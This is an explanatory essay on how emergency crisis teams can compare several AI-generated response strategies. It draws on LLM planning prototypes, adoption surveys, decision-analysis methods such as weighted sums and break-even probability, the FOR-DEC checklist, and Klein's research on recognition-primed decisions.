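# Weighing several AI-generated response strategies in a crisis

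## How crisis teams decide and what AI now offers them

A crisis management team, under one accountable leader, directs an organisation's or a public authority's response to an emergency such as a flood, chemical leak, wildfire, cyberattack or epidemic. Much of its work is choosing a response option, which is a complete strategy for dealing with the crisis, such as evacuating the district or keeping people indoors and sending in crews. Military writers call this a course of action. Staff used to write these options by hand, which is slow. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce several options, called AI proposals, in seconds. Teams have no more time to choose than before, so they may receive more strategies than they can read properly.

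### Who decides, and how long they have

The leader may be a mayor, a fire chief, a hospital director or a company's chief executive. Public agencies in the United States organise the people around the leader under the Incident Command System, a standard structure with sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. Operations staff run the crews. Planning staff collect reports, track the situation and write up the options, while logistics staff find out which vehicles, beds and supplies are available. Lawyers, press officers, technical specialists and representatives of the police, hospitals and utilities join as needed. The leader sets the goals of the response, decides how much risk to accept and on whose behalf, chooses which option to order, and answers for the result.

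Many real teams are far smaller than this. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) describes emergency managers as connectors and coordinators who depend on health agencies, public works departments, utilities and voluntary groups for most of the work. A tool that drafts options has an obvious appeal to someone who would otherwise do all the planning alone.

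What a team can do with a draft depends on how long it has to decide, which is the time until the harm arrives minus the time needed to act. If smoke will reach a hospital in six hours and moving the patients takes four, the director has two hours to decide.

A tunnel operator who sees smoke on a camera may have 90 seconds to close the entrances and set the fans. That is too little time to convene a team, so the operator acts alone, relying on training or a written instruction. A duty officer with 20 minutes to decide whether to evacuate a housing estate ahead of a wildfire can get a few colleagues on a call, look at one map and ask one round of questions, but she cannot check every figure. A water company with six hours to respond to contamination in a reservoir can follow something closer to the textbook process. It can telephone the hospitals, count its tankers, write out options and send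 a weak draft back for revision. But new laboratory results will also come in during that time, and an option that looked sound in the first hour may no longer be sound by the fifth.

### How a language model produces response options

A language model generates text one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it. The prompt (the text that the model receives) therefore shapes the model's plan without any retraining, which engineers call in-context learning. This is why it matters so much what the prompt says in its situation report, the doctrine or guidance that the team works under, and the constraints on what the team can do.

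Goecks and Waytowich (2023), of the US Army Research Laboratory, showed the whole sequence in an early prototype called DisasterResponseGPT. They put guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and examples of the output they wanted into the prompt. The user describes the scenario, the main objectives, the available assets and the main problems, and the system returns three plans. Each plan sets out an objective, the tasks and the teams assigned to them, the intended end state, and why the plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable. The user picks one plan and suggests changes, and the model rewrites it, repeating this until the user is satisfied. The drafts take seconds and the full exchange takes a few minutes. The same model writes the plan and the account of its feasibility, so that account is not an independent check.

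Goecks and Waytowich tested the system on one invented emergency. An earthquake in a Californian valley sets off a landslide that destroys houses and blocks the main road into a small city, and cracks in the hillside threaten another slide. The responders have an excavation team, two search units with dogs, a medical team and a geotechnical team. The human planner sent one dog unit into the city by another route while the excavators worked on the road. Of the three models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard), only GPT-3.5 also assigned anyone to survivors beyond the blockage. Goecks and Waytowich still judged the AI plans comparable to the human one. But one scenario, one human plan and the developers' own assessment are too little evidence to settle whether AI options are workable or really different from one another.

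The final GPT-4 plan in their example is just under 200 words long, which allows a rough estimate of reading time. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, three plans of that length would take about two and a half minutes. The tunnel operator would run out of time before finishing the second plan. The duty officer could read all three in an eighth of her 20 minutes.

A year later, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, applied the method to military planning. The prompt contains excerpts from military doctrine, the mission, the terrain and a list of units and their positions, and the commander can add an annotated satellite image. The system offers several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose and a sketch. The commander chooses one, asks for changes and approves the final version, which the system then runs repeatedly in an adapted version of the computer game StarCraft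 II. The test mission was an attack across a river with four bridges. Plans earned points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost points for retreats and losses.

The researchers report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than an expert human and than rival machine-learning methods. However, the enemy force held fixed defensive positions under the game's standard controls. Although the design allows freer human feedback, the researchers gave the same two scripted instructions every time to keep the comparison fair, so the trials measured how well the model used two prepared hints. The simulation runs after the commander approves a plan, so the commander chooses among the options before seeing a score for any of them.

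Some later designs split the work into stages. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) describes a system for handling computer failures that calls one very small model three times. The first call produces a diagnosis, the second a repair plan based on that diagnosis, and the third an assessment of the plan's risks. The user gets one plan instead of several. Separate stages are easier to inspect, but a mistaken diagnosis will lead to errors in both the plan and the risk assessment.

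Current practice in emergency offices seems simpler than any of these prototypes. An expert quoted by Greenberg and Anderson described giving an AI tool the standing plan, the current situation report and some key questions, then asking it for the critical tasks of the next operational period. An ordinary chatbot used this way can do most of what DisasterResponseGPT did, if someone asks it for several strategies and not just a task list. Long and numerous plans create a need for this kind of help. One participant in the same study complained of flipping through a 120-page plan during an incident, and another's city has more than 100 plans.

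Revising a plan deserves more care than it usually gets. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) examines how people and language models revise plans together, using a user study and a benchmark, neither of them about emergencies. The models revised most reliably when feedback addressed the whole plan, but people needed targeted feedback to keep the plan's structure stable. A crisis team that asks for a new evacuation route should therefore check whether the list of shelters has also changed.

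Crisis teams may also use older kinds of AI, which behave differently from language models. A forecasting model estimates what will happen, such as how far a fire will spread by midnight or how long traffic will take to clear, and leaves the planning to the team. An optimiser searches for the best sequence of actions under a stated goal and stated limits, such as the quickest allocation of 40 buses to 12 pick-up points. If the programmers have entered a limit as a hard constraint, the optimiser discards every plan that breaks it. Stating the same limit in a language model's prompt only makes it more likely that the plan will respect it, so somebody still has to check. However, a language model can handle a problem that nobody has reduced to numbers, and most crises are like this in their first hour.

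### Forms of advice and the errors they invite

The leader can receive the same analysis in four forms, which leave the team with very different amounts of work. The example here is an ammonia leak from a cold store.

| Form of advice | What the leader receives | What remains for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | A forecast of where the gas will drift and how many people live in its path | Thinking of options, comparing them and choosing |
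| Unranked list | Three options: keep people indoors, clear the nearest streets, clear the whole district | Comparing the options and choosing |
| Ranked list | The same three options in order of preference | Judging whether the order is right |
| Single recommendation | "Keep people indoors" | Accepting the advice, rejecting it or looking for an alternative |

DisasterResponseGPT and COA-GPT both give unranked lists. Some flood products that Jensen and colleagues catalogue turn forecasts of depth and timing directly into recommendations for protective action. The categories are less distinct than the table suggests, since even an unranked list has a first item and a map that shows only evidence may have one zone in red. Users can also change the form themselves, for example by asking a chatbot which of its three plans it prefers, which turns a list into a recommendation.

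Three things can go wrong once the advice arrives. Anchoring happens when the first value or option people see pulls their later judgement towards it. For example, a team that first reads a proposal to evacuate 500 people may then argue about 400 or 600, although the gas forecast supports 3,000. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without the checks one would make if the same advice came from elsewhere. An officer who would ring the highways office about a colleague's evacuation route might send the AI's route straight to the police. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Grist reported that after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a local emergency manager published a chatbot's inaccurate graphic of a threatened burst of high winds.

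The terms overlap, but people can show one bias without the others. An officer who skips the check shows automation bias even if the route turns out to be fine. A team can check an AI proposal conscientiously, find it wrong and still anchor on its numbers. Time pressure plausibly makes these biases worse, and some developers already plan for it. *DisasterLex* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing disaster data, warns that operators short of time may defer to the model instead of using their own expertise. It requires a qualified analyst to review the output before anyone acts on it, and it excludes generating evacuation orders from the tool's permitted uses.

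### How far emergency agencies use these tools

Two studies from August 2026 cover the United States most fully. Jensen and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, surveyed the market. Greenberg and Anderson held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations for Aspen Digital, a policy programme. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), which draws on both studies, describes AI adoption as uneven and informal.

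Crisis teams have many AI products to choose from. Jensen and colleagues counted 1,179 products that use some AI, from 717 companies, and 53 percent of the products are for the response phase. More than 40 percent are general tools not designed specifically for emergencies. Most need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut.

Many emergency offices lack access to AI. In a national survey published by Argonne National Laboratory in 2025, which Jensen and colleagues rely on, 58 percent of state emergency offices had some access, compared with fewer than a quarter of local offices. Only 11 percent at either level had an in-house AI resource, and 37 percent of local offices had no access and no way to get it. Offices serving more than 500,000 residents were more than twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. In a Deloitte (2025) survey, which drew 42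 responses from 55 state and territorial agencies, 79 percent wanted AI or machine learning that they did not yet use. The answers to both surveys are more than a year old, and access has probably risen since.

People also use AI more than official access suggests. Some participants in the Aspen Digital workshops used a language model that their organisation had approved. Others, or their staff, used personal accounts and said that they entered only public information. Managers whose organisations had not approved any tool worried that less experienced colleagues would miss errors and act on flawed results. Disaster experts told Grist that they believe unofficial use is widespread, although most agencies forbid it. The Aspen organisers chose whom to invite, so the workshops cannot provide percentages, but they do show that people use the tools for research, note taking, translation, summaries,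 exercise scenarios and, in some cases, incident action planning.

Incident action planning is the only one of those uses that comes close to proposing a strategy. The participants named 40 promising uses for AI, most often ones that help people understand the situation, such as predictive analytics and information synthesis. The 40 do not include generating rival response strategies. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), produced for the Department of Homeland Security, found a similar priority among practitioners, who asked for live data, maps and AI in one shared picture.

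The AI products on offer match the demand. Jensen and colleagues single out four groups of products as the most important to emergency offices for coordinating an incident, and none of the four is designed to generate competing strategies. The closest are the AI assistants that companies have begun to build into the software of emergency operations centres, where agencies coordinate a response. These assistants summarise the centre's data, draft situation reports and answer questions in ordinary language. In evacuations, too, AI mostly supplies inputs such as traffic forecasts and draft messages, and people issue the orders. EM1, a start-up that has contracts with about a hundred government agencies and school districts, told Grist that its clients use its software to work through plans and internal preparations, and that none of them yet automates weather alerts.

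So a team that compares three AI strategies during an emergency is still unusual. Doing so would take only a small change from current practice, because an assistant that already has the situation report will produce three strategies on request. It is less clear whether those strategies deserve attention. Jensen and colleagues did not test how any product performs, and they list whether language models can effectively support emergency management tasks as a question that still needs research.

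### Four views on using the proposals

Teams that do ask for several strategies can find four kinds of advice on how to use them. The first is to compare the proposals on criteria stated beforehand, so that the best option wins on its merits and the leader can explain the choice. The second is that an experienced leader does better to take the one workable action that the situation brings to mind and imagine how it would play out before ordering it. The third is to follow a rehearsed protocol, a response fixed and practised before the emergency, whenever its conditions are met. The fourth is that the main decision is how much of the choice the machine may make, and for which kinds of emergency, and that the organisation should settle this in advance.

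## The case for comparing options on stated criteria

Decision analysts, the writers of civil and military planning doctrine, and the airline trainers behind the FOR-DEC checklist all want teams to compare options, because they argue that nobody can tell how good an option is by looking at it alone. In July 2000 the crew of a Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hannover found after take-off that the landing gear would not retract. They planned to land in Vienna and flew on with the gear down, which drastically raised fuel consumption. When the copilot calculated that they had less fuel than expected, they kept to Vienna and passed up other airports on the way. The engines stopped, and the captain glided the aircraft down 600 metres short of the runway. Landing sooner was a simple idea, but somebody had to compare it with flying on to Vienna. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll,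 Proske and colleagues, 2016) uses the accident to argue for structured decisions, and notes that Austrian investigators listed the lack of alternative strategies among its causes.

Stated criteria also make it easier to see what a disagreement is about. Two team members may disagree about clearing the district around an ammonia leak because they expect the gas to drift different distances, which is a question for the technical specialist. Or they may agree about the gas but disagree about how much danger the crews should face, which the leader has to settle. The criteria also leave a record of reasons. Häske, Dorau and colleagues (2019) point out in *Development of an Adapted Model for Decision-Making to Improve Reasoning* that paramedics find it hard to justify a gut decision afterwards.

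Language models strengthen this case because they can draft a second and third option, so staff no longer have to stop at one to save time. Most of the remaining work is comparing the options.

### What planning doctrine and FOR-DEC require

FEMA's planning guide for American governments, Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101, has six steps. Planners form a team, study the situation, set goals and objectives, develop the plan, write and review it, then implement and maintain it. They compare options in the fourth step, where FEMA tells them always to consider at least two, because a single solution, though quicker to develop, may prove inadequate.

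The planners draw up a timeline for each option and mark when a leader will have to make a decision. They list the tasks, who is responsible for each, how long it takes, what must happen first and what resources it needs. They look for single points of failure, which are tasks that would make the whole operation fail if left undone. They also check that the option serves the goals, is feasible, and is acceptable to the people who would carry it out. Then they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each option against the goals, and take the choice to a senior official if it needs approval.

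FEMA's instruction for weighing options is brief and includes no formula. Its guidance on the related tests is more definite. FEMA wants planners to judge feasibility rigorously and in a standard way, but acknowledges that acceptability is largely subjective. Many teams then ask outside experts to look for false assumptions in their selected options.

FEMA wrote the guide for plans made before an incident, when there is more time, but its training material, *Comprehensive Planning Guide (CPG) 101*, describes the methods as usable for tactical planning too. An earlier edition, *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2010), argues that the process becomes second nature during operations if planners use it consistently beforehand. This prediction is plausible but would need testing.

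FOR-DEC is for people who have much less time. A working group of Lufthansa and German Aerospace Center specialists, set up in 1992, devised it as a mnemonic for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The crew establishes what is wrong, names the possible responses and considers the arguments for and against each. It then decides, settles who does what and when, and checks whether everything is still in order. The hyphen marks a pause before the decision, when the crew asks whether anything essential is missing. The flow model the group worked from also required a back-up option. Soll and colleagues report that crisis teams and military staff have since adopted FOR-DEC, and that it is mandatory in German nuclear power plants for exceptional events.

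### The methods and what each one needs

A team that has listed risks and benefits still has to combine them, and decision analysts have several ways to do this. Below, *a* and *b* are options, and *s* is a set of circumstances that may hold, such as wind blowing the ammonia towards the houses. *L(a, s)* is the loss from option *a* in those circumstances, on a single scale the team has chosen, and *p(s)* is the probability of those circumstances.

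Screening by hard constraints comes first. If *g(a)* is what option *a* demands and *c* is the limit, the option stays on the list only if

*g(a)* ≤ *c* for every constraint.

An evacuation that needs 60 ambulances drops out where there are 20, however well it would protect people.

Next the team can look for dominance. Let *vᵢ(a)* be the score of option *a* on criterion *i*, with higher scores better. Option *a* dominates option *b* if

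*vᵢ(a)* ≥ *vᵢ(b)* on every criterion, and *vᵢ(a)* > *vᵢ(b)* on at least one.

The team can then strike out *b* without deciding how much any criterion matters. Removing dominated options often leaves several on the list, because most serious options are best on at least one criterion.

The weighted sum produces a full ranking. Each criterion gets a weight *wᵢ*, the weights add up to 1, and the option with the highest total wins:

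*V(a)* = *w₁v₁(a)* + *w₂v₂(a)* + … + *wₖvₖ(a)*

Analysts call methods that compare options on stated criteria multi-criteria analysis. A high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, so analysts have to apply the constraints before scoring the options. Otherwise, an impossible evacuation could win on its other merits.

Expected loss deals with uncertainty. The team multiplies the loss in each set of circumstances by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the lowest total:

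*E(a)* = Σ *p(s)* × *L(a, s)*, summed over all the circumstances *s*.

This version assumes that the choice of option does not change the probabilities. That is true of clearing a street, which does not affect the wind, but if one option is to send a crew to close the valve, it changes the chance that the leak continues, so each option needs its own probabilities.

An average can also hide a catastrophe that the leader would refuse to risk. Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, illustrate this with two even-odds bets. One wins $10 or loses $5, and the other wins $1,000 or loses $950. Most people prefer the small bet, although the large one is worth ten times as much on average. A leader who feels the same way about casualties can set a hard constraint on the worst outcome.

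Minimax regret does without probabilities. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss of the best option in the same circumstances:

*R(a, s)* = *L(a, s)* − the lowest loss that any option has in *s*.

The team finds the largest regret for each option and chooses the option with the smallest one. A remote possibility therefore counts as much as a likely one. Adding an option can also reorder the existing ones, because a new option that does very well in one set of circumstances raises the regret of all the others in those circumstances. A language model will keep adding options whenever it is asked, so a team using this method should settle the list before calculating regret.

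The break-even probability may be the most useful of these methods in a hurry. Suppose that *a* is the cautious option and *b* the bolder one, and that the danger arrives with probability *p*. Let *C* be the extra loss from caution if the danger never comes, and *D* the extra loss from boldness if it does. The two options tie when (1 − *p*) × *C* = *p* × *D*, which gives

*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *D*).

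If an unnecessary evacuation does 2 units more harm than staying put, and staying put does 18 units more harm than evacuating when the gas arrives, then the two options are equally harmful when the chance of gas is 2/20, or 10 percent. Above that, evacuating is better, so the team can order the evacuation even if its forecaster cannot decide between 20 and 50 percent.

| Method | What the team must supply | If nobody can estimate the probabilities |
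|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints | Limits, and what each option demands | Works, if the option meets the limits in all the circumstances considered |
| Dominance | Which option is better on each criterion | Works, if the order on each criterion is the same in all the circumstances |
| Weighted sum | Scores and weights | Works only if the scores do not depend on which circumstances arise |
| Expected loss | Losses and probabilities | Fails |
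| Minimax regret | Losses in all the circumstances | Works |
| Break-even probability | Losses for two options, with and without the danger | Works if the team can say which side of the tie the probability lies on |

### How a ranking can turn on the weights

A weighted sum can look more certain than it is. For example, two options for the ammonia leak might be scored from 0 to 100 on two criteria. Keeping people indoors scores 60 for protection from the gas and 90 for ease of execution, while clearing the nearest streets scores 85 and 50. If protection carries 60 percent of the weight, keeping people indoors wins by 72 to 71. If it carries 65 percent, clearing the streets wins by 72.75 to 70.5.

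The two options tie when protection gets about 62 percent of the weight and ease gets the rest. Clearing the streets leads by 25 points on protection and trails by 40 on ease, and 40/(25 + 40) is 0.615. No crisis team can say with confidence that protection deserves 60 percent rather than 65, so the leader has no reason, on this scoring, to prefer either option.

A criterion's weight should measure how much the gap between the best and worst options on that criterion matters. People tend to base weights on how important the criterion is in general, so in an emergency they give speed a heavy weight. But if the options take 50, 52 and 55 minutes and all of them beat the deadline, speed should carry little weight.

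To check whether a disagreement over weights affects the choice, the team can calculate the weight at which the top two options tie, as above, and ask whether anyone would defend a weight that makes the second option win. It can also recalculate the totals with equal weights, and then with the weights of whoever disagrees most. If the same option keeps winning, there is no point in arguing further about weights. If the winner changes, the leader has to make the value judgement openly or choose on another ground, such as which option would be easier to reverse.

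Stated criteria don't protect a team that picks them after it has picked its favourite option. Decision analysts have long admitted that an analyst can get almost any result by structuring the problem to produce it. FOR-DEC can be abused in the same way, and Soll and colleagues quote an experienced captain who said that pilots tend to use it to justify a decision. So the team has to write down its criteria before anyone reads the proposals.

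### What the trials measured

Computer aids that generate and compare options are older than language models. Around 1980, American decision analysts wrote a prototype for military crises that ran on an IBM 5110, an early portable computer. It held ready-made models of five kinds of crisis, including hostage-taking and the evacuation of civilians from a foreign country. For an evacuation, the user ruled out impossible options, estimated how likely various events were, and rated the importance of four criteria, including the risk to the evacuees and the political risk. The program combined these answers with stored regret figures and suggested the four most promising types of option. It did not display their scores because the designers considered them inaccurate at that stage. In a second round, the user replaced the stored figures with estimates for the specific case. The designers found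 the program slow and difficult to operate and wanted to improve it before any field trial, so the prototype provides little evidence of whether it would have helped leaders choose better.

Leddo and colleagues checked decisions against the actual situation in a tactical exercise for the US Army. They gave some individuals and some groups aids for interpreting intelligence and for playing out courses of action. The aids added no significant time, and individuals with an aid assessed the situation more accurately. Groups with an aid, however, tended to recommend risky courses of action that were unlikely to succeed. Crisis teams are groups, so this result gives some reason to doubt that a comparison tool would improve their choices. But the aids did more than compare options, so the result is not direct evidence against using criteria that a team has fixed beforehand.

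Researchers and radiation officials in Finland have also tried multi-criteria analysis in nuclear emergency planning, using it to choose a strategy for protecting the population after a simulated accident. They judged that starting from their aims and having a neutral facilitator were both useful. This suggests that the participants accepted the method, but a simulation of this kind cannot show whether the chosen strategy would have protected more people.

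Much of the research on FOR-DEC does not show that crews who use it have fewer accidents. All 14 German-speaking pilots who answered Soll and colleagues said they had used it successfully. The aviation researcher Wen-Chin Li compared four decision acronyms across six scenarios and reported that FOR-DEC was the most applicable.

A simulator study gives evidence closer to actual behaviour. In *Pilots' Decision-Making under High Workload*, Gontar, Porstner and colleagues (2015) gave 60 two-pilot crews a hydraulic leak that jammed the nose gear, with about 30 minutes of fuel left. The researchers had expected experienced pilots to act mostly on the first workable option, but 66 percent of the 108 pilots whose decisions they could classify had compared options. Instructors rated these pilots higher for planning and for reviewing and changing the plan, although their overall ratings were not significantly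 different. The researchers did not assign crews to either approach or set out to judge which led to better outcomes. They also counted a crew as comparing options if either pilot said so afterwards, which will have raised the share.

Häske and colleagues taught 20 paramedic students a German adaptation of FOR-DEC that adds a question about whether the paramedic is able and authorised to carry out the measure. In practice scenarios, the share of the model's steps that the students considered rose from 57.8 to 88.9 percent. Attention to risks rose most, from 33.3 to 93.3 percent. Attention to alternatives rose from 60 to 86.7 percent, but with so few students that increase could be due to chance. The study had no control group, and the researchers measured whether students went through the steps they had just learned, not whether patients did better.

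The best-controlled evidence concerns acronyms other than FOR-DEC. Li (2006) found that training in such methods improved pilots' assessment of the situation and their management of risk, but slowed their responses. *The evaluation of product and process for in-flight decision-making training* describes what appears to be the same trial, in which the researchers randomly assigned 41 air force pilots to a trained or an untrained group. The training covered SHOR (stimuli, hypotheses, options, response) and DESIDE, a similar method that begins with detecting and estimating the problem. The results support structured decision-making in general, but the trial did not test FOR-DEC. *The evaluation of the decision making processes employed by cadet pilots* denies that any empirical research suggests that such acronyms improve decisions. That is hard to reconcile with Li's trial, but Soll and colleagues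 also knew of no study that had measured the benefit of these aids in everyday flying.

A further doubt concerns the order of the steps. Mohrmann and Field (2017), in *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck*, criticise FOR-DEC and similar methods for moving in a straight line from diagnosis to planning, when the facts of a complex failure often become clear only after the crew has begun to act. They propose that crews first stabilise the aircraft and then cycle between understanding, action and planning. Their evidence is thin, as training in the new strategy did not by itself produce the behaviour they wanted in a simulator experiment with 14 crews. Defenders of FOR-DEC can reply that its final check is supposed to send the crew back to the beginning. The criticism still applies to a crisis team that scores its options once and is still following the highest-scoring one hours later.

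### Short forms for short deadlines

The most common complaint about FOR-DEC is that it takes too long. Ten of the 14 pilots Soll and colleagues surveyed wanted a shorter version for urgent situations. One said that during a fire on board, the crew should land at the nearest possible airport, and that discussing alternatives would only make things worse. Soll and colleagues largely agree. They recommend FOR-DEC when no clear procedure exists, time pressure is not critical, and a wrong decision would have severe consequences, and they attribute its use in other situations to faulty training.

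They also describe two adapted forms. PRO FOR!DEC adds a preliminary stage in which the crew states the problem, looks for an existing procedure, divides up the work and makes sure somebody is still flying the aircraft. If a procedure solves the problem, the crew can skip the comparison. FOReDEC, which the airline Luxair introduced in 2014, replaces the hyphen with a small *e* for experience. The crew asks whether anyone has seen the situation before, and a solution that worked then can shorten the rest of the process. Luxair printed the questions on a card that fits into a crew badge.

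In Luxair's training example, the cabin loses pressure. The crew follows the written procedure and descends, and only then uses FOReDEC to decide whether to continue to the destination or divert. Crisis teams can likewise separate the first action from the main choice of strategy, since the two rarely have the same deadline.

Decision analysts save time by preparing the comparison in advance. A city can agree on its criteria, hard constraints and rough weights for a chemical leak before one happens, so that during the emergency it only has to list and score the options. The designers of the early military aids worked this way, but for one of their programs they decided not to store options in advance because these depended too much on the situation. A language model can now draft the options from the situation report.

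The duty officer with 20 minutes to decide about a wildfire has no time for a full table of scores, but she can compare the proposals without one. She can discard any that break a hard constraint, keep the best two that remain, and ask the fire service only whether the chance of the fire reaching the estate is above or below the break-even point. The tunnel operator with 90 seconds has no time even for that, so any comparison of his options has to happen before the smoke appears.

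## The case for testing one option drawn from experience

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, argues that experienced commanders seldom need to compare options, because the first action that occurs to them is usually good enough to be worth testing. He began interviewing fire officers in the 1980s and expected to hear about difficult choices. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's training firm, ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief he met said he did not make decisions and only followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted nobody had written it down.

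Klein found a similar pattern among military planners. *Strategies of Decision Making* (Klein, 1989) describes an army brigade staff working out how to delay an enemy advance. The operations officer wanted to crater a road through a wood, mine the sides and shell the enemy when it stopped. His colleagues objected that forward observers could not call in artillery there, and that scatterable mines, which somebody suggested instead, would not work among trees. He gave up the site and chose open ground. The staff had no time to list and score every site on the map. They made 27 decisions in five hours, about 20 of them in less than a minute each, and compared options side by side for only one.

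Klein objects that lists of options separate the choice from the reading of the situation. In many staff exercises, he writes, the officers already know which option they prefer and fill out the list with ones they have rejected. The commander then picks one, after the subordinates have done the harder job of working out what is going on. Klein would prefer the commander and staff to examine the situation together and raise objections then, while criticism can still improve the plan. A crisis team that pastes its situation report into a chatbot and asks for three strategies has a worse version of this problem, because it can get the list before anyone on the staff has understood the situation.

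### How recognition leads to a decision

Klein calls the alternative the recognition-primed decision. An expert recognises the type of situation, thinks of an action that usually works in it, and tests that action mentally before ordering it. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) illustrates the process with a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander sees no smoke from the front, walks round the side and finds the laundry chute burning in the basement. He recognises a vertical shaft fire that has only just started.

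That recognition gives him four things at once. He knows which cues to look for, above all how far up the chute the fire has climbed. He expects that his crews can get above the flames in time. He has a realistic goal, putting the fire out, and he knows the typical action, sending hoses to the first and second floors.

The crews report that the fire has already passed the second floor. This contradicts the commander's expectation, so he looks again and sees, from the front of the building, smoke coming from under the eaves. He pictures the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke along the corridor. It is now a different type of fire, and the other elements change with it. The goal becomes search and rescue, the front stairs matter because people will have to leave by them, and he expects the fire to spread fast enough to threaten the evacuation. He stops the attack on the fire, calls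 for a second unit and sends his crews to search the rooms. They get everyone out, although the building is gutted. He does not compare two plans at either point.

A failed expectation can be useful even when the expert cannot explain it. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes an officer who led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the center of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, noise and effect of the water did not fit together as they do in an ordinary house fire.

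When the typical action might not suit the case, a commander imagines carrying it out before deciding. In another incident from the same study, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass while two firefighters held her. The commander considered three options in less than a minute. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected it. A second kind of strap had the same fault, and he could not think of a way to adapt it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind with one buckle.

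He had considered four possibilities one at a time, without comparing any two. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough without searching for the best. One advantage in an emergency is that the commander always has an action ready if the roof starts to collapse, while someone still scoring options in a table does not.

### What the fireground study counted

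Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. They identified 156 decision points, or moments when the officer could have done something else. By the officers' estimates, 132 of these decisions took less than a minute. The researchers classed 127 of the 156 as recognition of a familiar type of situation or, in three cases, of a particular past event.

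Accounts of how often the officers compared options differ, partly because the original report contains more than one count.

| What is counted | Decision points | Options compared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents, in the table of results | 156 | 18 | 11.5% |
| All incidents, in the discussion | 156 | 16 | 10.3% |
| Without the pumping station fire | 134 | 10 | 7.5% |
| The pumping station fire alone | 22 | 8 | 36.4% |

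ShadowBox Training reports that 117 of 134 decisions were recognition-primed, excluding those made at the pumping station fire. It then says that most of the decisions that were not recognition-primed came from that fire. This cannot be right, because 17 such decisions are among the 134 that exclude the fire, compared with 12 at the pumping station.

The pumping station fire matters because it resembled a crisis team's problem more closely than the other incidents did. It burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. Several departments had trouble coordinating, nobody was clearly in command at first, and the officers eventually brought in consultants. The officers made many of their decisions in meetings that lasted hours, and they compared options more often than officers did in the other incidents.

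The way the researchers identified decision points also raises the share of decisions classed as recognition. Officers usually could not name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. An expert has little reason to weigh a foolish option. When Klein and colleagues later counted only the difficult command decisions in another group of fire incidents, the share was lower, at 58 percent among experts and 46 percent among novices. Among cadets in their first ten days of training as tank platoon leaders, it was 42 percent. But the researchers counted any sign of a comparison as a comparison, even one that the officer had abandoned, so these figures may understate recognition.

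Naval officers relied on it even more. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports an analysis of decisions in the combat information centres of AEGIS cruisers, ships built around an automated air-defence system. Officers chose 94 percent of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement. For the other 6 percent, they worked out a more general strategy from past experience, though they did not necessarily compare options. The rules had already narrowed the choice, so the figure reflects officers' knowledge of tactics as much as their ability to improvise.

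Most of the airline pilots with the jammed nose gear did compare options, but they had far longer to decide than a fire commander usually gets.

### Whether the first option is a good one

Interviews with experts show how they decide but don't establish whether they decide well. Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge whether the officers' decisions were correct, but they did find some errors. The overpass rescue nearly failed. Ladder belts are made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped through hers and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists, but ropes had gone out of use as rescue tools and the idea had not occurred to him. Imagining how an option would play out can expose its faults, but a better option may still not come to mind.

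Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab tested the quality of first options with handball players. The players watched a video of an attack that stopped at a critical moment, named the first move they thought of, then added others and picked the best. First moves tended to be better than later ones, and players who dropped their first idea for a later one usually ended up with something worse. This supports stopping early when all the ideas come from one skilled person, who tends to think of the best ones first. An AI's options don't come from that person's memory, so a commander can't use the finding to decide whether to ignore them. Handball players have also seen the results of thousands of moves, each within seconds.

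The most relevant trials of planning by a whole staff are Peter Thunholm's at the Swedish National Defence College. He compared army planning groups that used the conventional procedure, in which the staff develops and compares several courses of action, with groups that used a method based on Klein's model. In that method, the commander names a preferred option while the staff is still analysing the mission. The staff fills in the detail, plays the option through against the enemy's likely moves and turns it into orders. They compare it with another option only if they find one that looks clearly better, and then they imagine how each would turn out instead of scoring both on a common list of criteria.

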